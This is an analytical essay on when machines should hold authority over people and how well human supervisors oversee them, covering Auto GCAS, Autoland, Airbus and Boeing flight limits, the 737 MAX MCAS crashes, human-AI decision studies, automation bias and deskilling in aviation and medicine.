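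### Auto GCAS: the machine takes the controls and gives them back

TCAS depends on a pilot who is conscious and willing to comply. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in a hard turn and fly into the ground. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for these cases, and the Air Force put it into service on the F-16 in 2014.

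The system takes the aircraft's position and motion from its navigation equipment and compares them with a stored map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. This is around step 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that the pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick.

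An unconscious pilot can't use that override, but it makes conscious pilots more willing to accept the system. They fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a device that kept interfering. The engineers therefore set their priorities in an unusual order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and then avoid collisions. Auto GCAS intervenes so late that an alert pilot will nearly always have pulled up already.

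In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. His F-16 dived at more than 600 knots while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive. The system's developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. Any such count depends on judging what would have happened without the system, but this is usually easy, because a jet diving at that speed with nobody flying it would hit the ground within seconds.

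### Autoland: a crew that chose not to take back control

Garmin's Autoland is for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It selects an airport using data on terrain, weather and fuel, announces the plan over the radio, lands and stops the aircraft. A pilot can cancel it at any time by disconnecting the autopilot.

Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers on board. The system started automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It broadcast a recorded radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and some early news reports repeated this.

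The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, gave a different account, saying that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They left Autoland on because they were over mountains in icing conditions and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They also couldn't keep part of the system's help while flying the rest themselves. They monitored it and were ready to take over.

The landing therefore shows that Autoland works in a real emergency, but not that it saved two lives, because the pilots might well have landed safely themselves. They let the system fly the plane but kept the authority to take back control.

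### Airbus limits and Boeing limits

Auto GCAS and Autoland intervene in emergencies, but the flight computers on an Airbus can overrule the pilot at any point in an ordinary flight. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus computers have interpreted the pilot's movements of a small sidestick. The computers measure speed, bank and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

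In normal operation, if an Airbus pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers keep the aircraft from stalling. They also keep it from banking beyond 67 degrees and limit the load on it to 2.5 times the force of gravity. On Boeing's computer-controlled airliners, the 777 and the 787, the controls become heavier near similar limits, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past them.

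The argument for Airbus's approach is that a frightened pilot can apply full control at once without worrying about losing the aircraft. When Chesley Sullenberger landed an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 with no engine power, the flight control software let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. But American investigators noted that the software also held the nose slightly lower than he commanded just before the aircraft hit the water.

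Defenders of Boeing's approach want pilots to be able to damage an aircraft if the alternative is losing it. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g, twice the certified limit. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, although hard limits on bank and angle of attack might have prevented the fall.

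Accident rates don't settle the dispute, because both manufacturers' computer-controlled airliners crash very rarely, and their fleets differ in age, routes and training as well as in this design choice.

The more informative failures are those in which an Airbus acted on bad data. The computers compare three sources, and when the data appear unreliable, they normally drop the hard limits and give the pilots more direct control. (Ice triggered such a change on Air France 447 in 2009, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft.) But the computers can accept false readings. In 2008 one of the three units on a Qantas A330 sent brief false readings of the angle of attack, and a software flaw let some of them through. The computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. In 2014 two of the three sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position, so the computers rejected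 the correct readings from the third. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control by switching off some of its data units.

### MCAS: one faulty sensor against the crew

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s. At high angles of attack the engine housings produce extra lift, so a pilot approaching a stall would have felt less resistance in the controls than regulators require. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

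The original version of MCAS read the angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the tail for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they stopped. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic tail movements, but it did not stop MCAS. Two other switches cut power to the tail motor, after which the crew had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

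On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. All 189 people on board died. The crew on the previous flight had met the same fault and survived by cutting power to the motor that moved the stabilizer.

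By 10 March 2019, when a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, pilots had received instructions to use those switches. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the wheel against the force of the air. They restored power, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The pilots formally had the last word in both cases, because they could switch MCAS off. In practice, they had to identify the cause while several warnings were going off at once, and act before the tail had moved too far.

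### The conditions for machine authority

TCAS and Auto GCAS are the clearest successes here, and they have five features in common. There are only seconds to act, and the machine has better information than the people. It has one narrow goal, which everyone shares, and its sensors don't depend on whatever has just failed. People get control back afterwards.

Urgency does not justify giving MCAS the last word. At Überlingen, the collision came 36 seconds after the advisory, too soon for a crew to gather better evidence. But the 737s were nowhere near a stall when MCAS first acted, so no emergency required a machine to decide. MCAS then caused an emergency, and the Lion Air captain struggled against it for several minutes.

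MCAS also had less information than the pilots. It relied on a single sensor reading, which was wrong, while the pilots could compare instruments on both sides of the cockpit and could see or feel that the nose was not dangerously high.

MCAS comes closest to passing the test of a shared goal, since everyone on an aircraft wants to avoid a stall. But its design didn't account for the ground. TCAS never orders a descent below about 1,100 feet, and ground warnings override its advisories. Even when a system has a narrow goal, its designers have to specify when something else matters more.

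ICAO had set a demanding standard for independent sensors. Engineers considered feeding TCAS more data to reduce its many unnecessary advisories, but decided against it because an error in that data could then have misled both the controllers and the system meant to catch their mistakes. Even so, TCAS is not fully independent, since it and the controllers' radar both rely on the altitude that each aircraft reports. Most airliners also carry only one TCAS unit. This is tolerable because a false advisory usually causes a few hundred feet of needless climb or descent. A false reading in MCAS could destroy the aircraft, yet Boeing used one sensor. Adding more sensors is not always enough, because several can fail together for the same reason, as the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight did.

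The pilots regained control largely in name only. MCAS stopped after each push but started again within seconds, and at high speed the Ethiopian crew wasn't strong enough to trim the plane by hand.

Autoland shows that not every kind of handover has to meet these conditions. The King Air's pilots had many minutes to act, but letting the machine fly was still reasonable because they could disengage it at any time. The conditions matter most when people give up a decision, or when taking it back is so difficult that they have in practice given it up.

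Überlingen and the 737 MAX crashes also suggest a sixth condition, that people must know in advance what the machine will do and whose order prevails. The Tupolev crew's manual gave contradictory guidance on whose order to follow, and the Lion Air crew's manual didn't describe the system they were trying to counteract.

Boeing's redesign addressed most of these failures. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Boeing also added it to the manuals and pilot training. American regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

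## What a human supervisor adds to a better machine

Organisations rarely hand a decision entirely to a machine. More often, the machine acts or recommends while a person watches and can override it. Even when the machine is better at the task, this supervisor can catch some of its mistakes, but she can also override its correct decisions. To tell the two apart she needs attention, time and information, and the job may not give her any of them.

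### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and a person 90%, on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the machine gets wrong. Out of 1,000 scans, we would expect:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 855 | 95 |
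| Machine wrong | 45 | 5 |

She and the machine disagree about 140 scans, or 14%, and she is right about 45 of those, roughly a third. If she overrides the machine every time they disagree, the pair is right 90% of the time, the same as she would be alone, and if she never overrides it, the pair matches the machine's 95%. If she overrode it only when she was right, the pair would reach 99.5%, missing just the five scans that both misread.

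Her value therefore depends on what she does in the 140 disagreements, of which the machine is right in 95 and she is right in 45. She improves on the machine only if the rate at which she overrides its errors is more than 95/45, or about 2.1, times the rate at which she overrides its correct decisions. If she overrides it in 80% of the disagreements where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong, accuracy rises to 96.7%. If those rates are 60% and 30%, accuracy falls slightly, to 94.9%. If she tosses a coin each time they disagree, it falls to 92.5%.

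The threshold of 2.1 is the machine's odds of being right (19 to 1) divided by the supervisor's (9 to 1), and it rises steeply as the machine improves. If the machine were right 99% of the time, the same supervisor would have to catch errors at 11 times the rate at which she cancels correct decisions, and even perfect overriding would raise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

In practice the errors may not be independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and machines may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. If the supervisor could correctly read only half of the 50 scans that the machine misreads, while still being right 90% of the time overall, the threshold would rise to 3 and the best possible result would fall to 97.5%. But if each machine error she catches would have done ten times as much harm as each error she introduces,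 the original threshold drops from 2.1 to about 0.2, and even a poor supervisor is worth having.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the general conditions under which a pair outperforms both of its members. One member must be able to identify and correct the other's errors case by case. Our supervisor therefore has to know something about the scan in front of her, because if she knew only the two overall accuracies, her best choice would always be to defer to the machine.

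Meehl, whose comparisons of clinicians with formulas began this line of research, called such situations "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict very well who will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that a man has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction about him. A supervisor can also know something about a whole class of cases. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 scans come from an old scanner, and the machine reads only 60% of those correctly while the person still reads 90% correctly. If she decides those 50 and leaves the rest to the machine, accuracy rises from 95% to 96.5%, and she never has to judge an individual disagreement between herself and the machine.

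### What happens when people and machines decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured a person alone, a machine alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39.

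The combination of person and machine outperformed both by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but did worse than the machine by 0.54 when the machine was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the 0.54 loss is close to a direct measurement of how a supervisor affects a better machine's performance, at least in a laboratory.

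Two of the tasks show the difference because the same research team used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a machine that was right 73% of the time on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the machine. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the machine. If the errors were independent, at least one of the two was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The pairs could therefore have beaten their better member by about 15 points on the reviews and 14 on the birds, but they scored four points below it on the reviews and nine points above it on the birds.

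Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine that does it. If so, the people best equipped to supervise a machine are those who can outperform it, and a machine that outperforms everyone has no such supervisor. In an analysis of seven clinical cases, Campagner and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call a "dominance trap". When the algorithm is much stronger, people may stop correcting it, even where they could have done so.

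The problem may not be limited to older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can oversee AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it was restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the team behind the 2024 analysis, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

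The update deserves some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the human researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The larger loss is also based on only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons, because the others didn't include the AI working alone.

A trial that doesn't test the machine alone can make human supervision look better than it is. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. With an AI assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. These gains show how much the assistant helps the reviewers, and they give a court that must keep a human reviewer good reason to use one. Measuring how much the reviewers add requires comparing their assisted work with the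 assistant's work alone.

The experiments also suggest better ways to combine people and machines. In the 2024 analysis, the losses came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something showed an average gain of 0.19, though this could have been chance. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the work in advance, too few to support a conclusion, but the 2026 update also found better results where people and machines divided some of the labour. This is only a correlation, but it fits the example of the old scanner, where the person does well by taking over a defined part of the work and leaving the rest to the machine.

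Most of these studies measure average performance on tasks that researchers chose, often with crowdworkers as participants, so they provide little evidence about disasters. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth keeping a person who lowers average accuracy if she prevents rare errors with very serious consequences. She can do that only if she is still paying attention when one occurs.

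### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Participants in an experiment look at every case, but the supervisor of an automatic system may have nothing to correct for weeks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the trouble with this job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate a task because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they do not know how to automate. The operator's remaining work is mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

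People are bad at monitoring, and Bainbridge called the job of monitoring an automated system impossible. She cited vigilance research reporting that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information more quickly than the operator, the operator cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

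Even an attentive supervisor tends to look where the machine directs her. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flying task. Some students had an automated aid that usually told them when something needed a response. When the aid missed events that the instruments showed, these students responded to 59% of them, while students without the aid responded to 97%. Experts can show this bias too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

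Automation bias makes a supervisor override too few of the machine's errors, and distrust makes her override too many of its correct decisions. Telling her to be more sceptical may just replace the first problem with the second. She needs to get better at judging whether she or the machine is wrong when they disagree, and a general warning doesn't teach her that.

A notorious failure to monitor a self-driving car happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car running Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency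 braking when its own software was driving, and had built in a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms.

That left the operator behind the wheel as the main safeguard. The investigators found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Her inattention was a cause of the crash, but it was predictable in the job Uber had given her, and the investigators also criticised the company for not guarding against it. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

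The car in the Tempe crash was experimental, and nobody had shown that it drove better than people, so the crash is weak evidence about how to supervise a machine with Waymo's record. It does show that a person's presence can make a design seem safe enough without other protection. At 43 mph a car covers more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and automatic braking early in that time could have saved Herzberg's life whether or not anyone was watching.

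The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were awake and responded at once, but they did not understand what had happened. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had just left for a rest break and two copilots were at the controls when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One copilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

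The BEA, the French accident investigator, found that valid speed readings returned within about a minute. Until then, the crew could have held the aircraft's normal pitch and engine power. Instead, the copilot mostly kept pulling back while a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning later stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data, and it came back when he correctly lowered the nose. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

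This is the takeover Bainbridge had worried about. The automation flew the aircraft through hours of routine cruise and handed control back when its own data had become unreliable. Within seconds, the copilots had to work out what was wrong, calm themselves and fly by hand at high altitude. They had not been trained to do this with unreliable speed readings, so the problem was one of practice as well as attention. Other crews had met the same kind of icing and kept control. But in a handover like this, the outcome depends on how quickly two surprised people can rebuild an understanding of the situation that they did not need a minute earlier.

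### One pilot or two in cruise

Even when the autopilot is flying, a second pilot in the cockpit may make a flight safer. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a modest reduction in cockpit staffing, called extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would stay at the controls during cruise on long flights while the other slept. The autopilot would be engaged throughout. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned research on whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots in the cockpit. In 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpit designs, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

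*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives detailed reasons, one of which is that a lone pilot may become incapacitated without anyone noticing. It cites an experiment in which a pilot simulated subtle incapacitation, and the colleague in the next seat took a minute and a half on average to detect it, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. That is slow, but no existing instrument can match it across the whole range of signs, which includes sweating, strange inputs and incoherent talk. A colleague can also ask a question and listen to the answer. During cruise, software that relies on odd control inputs may take a long time to detect a problem, because even a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch the controls.

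Subtle incapacitation may be fairly common among flight crews. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes a survey in which crew members noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The figure probably includes severe tiredness, and pilots who had seen an episode may have been more willing to respond to the survey. The report also cites American data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 cases. The two kinds of flight used different aircraft, and accident records may omit lone pilots who recovered in time to land. None of the lone pilots had an automatic landing system like Garmin's Autoland.

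Fatigue is a related problem. In a simulator experiment, 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue while one pilot was at the controls. Those pilots said they were bored throughout, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The proposal would therefore put one pilot in much the position Bainbridge described, while the other pilot, who might have kept her awake, sleeps elsewhere in the aircraft.

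Waking the colleague doesn't immediately restore a two-pilot crew. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can impair judgment for up to 35 minutes, and people are poor at telling when their own has passed. A procedure could bar the woken pilot from decisions until it passes, but pilots in the experiments found this unrealistic, especially if that pilot was the captain. Some emergencies also require action in less than a minute. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on an oxygen mask.

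The remaining reason with a direct bearing on supervision is cross-checking. Two pilots routinely check each other's decisions, and a lone pilot can only check her own. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot at the controls chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error came to light only when the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. (The researchers also raised a plainer difficulty, which is that a lone pilot cannot leave for the toilet.)

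Not all the evidence favors a second pilot. Rutten and colleagues found no difference in how well crews handled an engine fire after the solo period had been cut short, although the resting pilot was by then already awake and in the cockpit, and few crews took part. The manufacturers gave no details of several systems they plan to add, so the researchers could not count those systems in the design's favor. They conclude that nobody has shown one pilot to be as safe as two, which is a weaker claim than that one pilot is more dangerous. A second pilot also doesn't guarantee safety, since Air France 447 crashed with two pilots awake at the controls.

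Still, a second pilot differs from the operator in Tempe in ways that ought to matter. Her own tasks, such as handling the radio, keep her informed about the flight. She watches her colleague as well as the machine, and can notice problems that no sensor measures. An autopilot can hold altitude better than any pilot, but much of her contribution is to decisions it doesn't make, such as where to land with a sick passenger.

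### When supervision is a formality

Policymakers often require human supervision in laws and official guidelines without checking whether it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green 2021) examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot supervise algorithms as required, since they defer to wrong advice and override correct advice. Because the policies are written as if people could, they lend legitimacy to algorithms that agencies perhaps should not use at all, and they let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm.

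Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any proposed human supervision works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

One reply is that supervision fails because organisations design it badly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, suitable access to information about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds practical requirements. Overseers should know that they may override the machine, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. If overriding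 slows them down, that should not damage their careers.

Lack of time can by itself make human oversight ineffective. The Ford School's 2025 article *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* quotes Green as saying that overseers work to tight schedules and have many cases to review. An official who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. She may have full legal authority to reject any of them, but she can rarely find out enough about a case to use that authority well.

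*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that it also matters which cases people review. If a system sends them only its low-confidence cases, even an excellent reviewer will never see its confident mistakes. The study's experiment covered one task and one model and did not test any reviewers, but the point holds in general.

These replies only partly answer Green. They describe conditions under which supervision could work, and he can accept them all and still ask an agency to show that its own staff meet them. The agency could use the override arithmetic to test this, by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary work and counting how often reviewers cancel the machine's errors and how often they cancel its correct decisions. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including those the machine makes with high confidence. If the ratio of cancelled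 errors to cancelled correct decisions is too low, the agency can give reviewers more time or better information, or let them decide only the kinds of case in which they do better. If none of these changes raises the ratio enough, their review doesn't improve accuracy, though there may be other reasons to want a person to decide.

Such a test works less well for disasters, because they are too rare to count. For these, one has to look at whether the supervisor's job provides information that the machine lacks, enough to do to stay alert, and enough time to stop a problem after noticing it. A second pilot usually has all three during cruise. The operator in Tempe could see the road but had little to do that would keep her attention on it. Pilots who receive a TCAS order lack the time, which is one reason they must normally obey it.

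The aviation regulator EASA wants those who would remove a pilot to show that flights stay as safe, while Green wants agencies that rely on a supervisor to show that she improves their decisions. These demands are compatible because both require comparing how the whole system performs with and without the person, rather than measuring the machine's accuracy alone.

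## How skills fade when the machine does the work

A comparison of a system's performance with and without its human supervisor holds only for the time it was made, because people's skill depends on how much they practise. Deskilling is the loss of a human skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the work, and it can reinforce itself. When the machine takes the routine cases, people practise less and get worse at the task. The machine's lead over them then grows even if nobody has improved the machine, and the larger lead becomes a reason to hand over more cases.

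To improve on the machine, the supervisor who checked scans had to cancel its errors at more than 2.1 times the rate at which she cancelled its correct decisions. If lack of practice lowered her accuracy from 90% to 80%, the required ratio would rise to 4.75. Her employer might then find that her reviews reduced accuracy and remove her, even though part of the machine's lead over her would come from the employer's decision to give it the work.

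Deskilling can also turn delegating a decision into ceding it. A hospital may keep the formal power to take a decision back from a machine, but once nobody on its staff can make that decision well, the hospital has lost the ability to take it back, perhaps without ever choosing to.

People can lose the ability to do a task, the ability to judge whether a machine has done it well, or the chance to learn it in the first place. These losses don't always happen together. A retired surgeon may no longer be fit to operate but still recognise a bad operation. A trainee who has only watched a robot operate may never learn to do it.

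### Doing the task without the machine

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to keep their skills sharp. Only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.

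The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. On arrival at an unfamiliar airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time with the autopilot on and 15% of the time with neither aid. With neither aid, they went off course only once in 48 chances. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of these differences. A 1971 experiment found a similar pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were.

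Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores for comparison, so they could show which skills were weak but had to infer that those skills had declined.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the system's introduction with 648 from the three months after. The share of patients in whom the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

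The study can't establish what caused the fall, because other things also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

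A better test would track detection rates over the same months at similar clinics without AI. If those rates fell just as much, the AI would probably not be the cause.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is a poor explanation. These doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and they were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. They seem more likely to have got used to the machine's help and looked less carefully, which is roughly what Budzyń and colleagues suspect. If so, the effect is closer to automation bias than to forgetting, and it might disappear once doctors stop using the machine.

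A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Some of the seven did few examinations in the last period, and after the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the results before and after AI were almost the same.

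The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also hadn't helped them, so they may never have come to rely on it. For the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over the average of about 17 months between the first and last periods could have hidden some deskilling. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), avoided part of this problem by installing AI in half of a centre's examination rooms and tracking both halves for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline.

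The Polish figures also show how deskilling could distort a comparison between people and machines. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which looks like a gain of 2.9 points over the 22.4% they managed without it in the same months. But the rate before the AI arrived was 28.4%, 3.1 points higher than the rate with AI, although this difference could be due to chance. If using AI makes doctors less careful on the days without it, trials that compare the two kinds of day will overstate how much the AI helps. A fair test of the performance argument therefore has to compare the machine with people who are still in practice.

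### Judging whether the machine did it well

The pilots in the 747 simulator had much more trouble with the mental side of flying. When Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which plans and follows the route, 15 of the 16 could still tune the older radio beacons and reach the first one. But only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading as they climbed away. They mostly remembered how to work the equipment but failed to keep track of where they were and what came next.

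The researchers then introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't check it against the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, as on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of them triggered it at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

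The abilities that seem to fade are the ones a pilot needs to supervise an autopilot. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep them only by following along while the computer flies. They asked the pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes, and those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since pilots whose minds wander easily might navigate worse however much they practised.

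Programmers who work with AI face a version of the same difficulty, because AI can take them into work they never knew how to do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and about 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. According to the paper, AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to judge it. They will find that hardest in work they couldn't have done themselves. The survey recorded what developers said about their work and did not test how well they checked it.

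Even people who can do a task themselves may not understand a machine's output well when they use it for that task. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 programming students, those with AI finished one task in an average of 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 minutes for those without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without it. Recall isn't a direct test of judgment, since a programmer can reread a forgotten line, but the AI group also scored lower on a quiz about the material.

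### Learning the task in the first place

Beginners are easier to study than experts because researchers can randomly assign some of them to use AI and later test everyone without it. The results range from clear losses in skill to clear gains.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of these trials. In one by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those who could use an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students given a version that offered hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and had no detectable loss on the exam. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found that software engineers who had AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards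 than those without it, and hadn't finished significantly faster.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the clearest gain. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students randomly allowed to use AI then scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Some students broke the rules during that test, which may explain about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068).

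The fixed time limit may explain much of the difference between this result and the losses. Both groups worked for about the same amount of time, and the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside the laboratory, a student who finishes early can do something else. The experiment shows that students can learn more from an hour of study with AI, but not that they will learn more overall, and Contractor and Reyes do not claim that they will.

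What learners ask the AI to do also matters. Most of the AI users in this experiment asked it to explain things, but 9% had it do the work for them. The essays from that 9% were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, working alone, they wrote slightly worse essays than those students. Only a handful of people used AI this way, though, and because they chose to, they may have been less interested in the subject to begin with.

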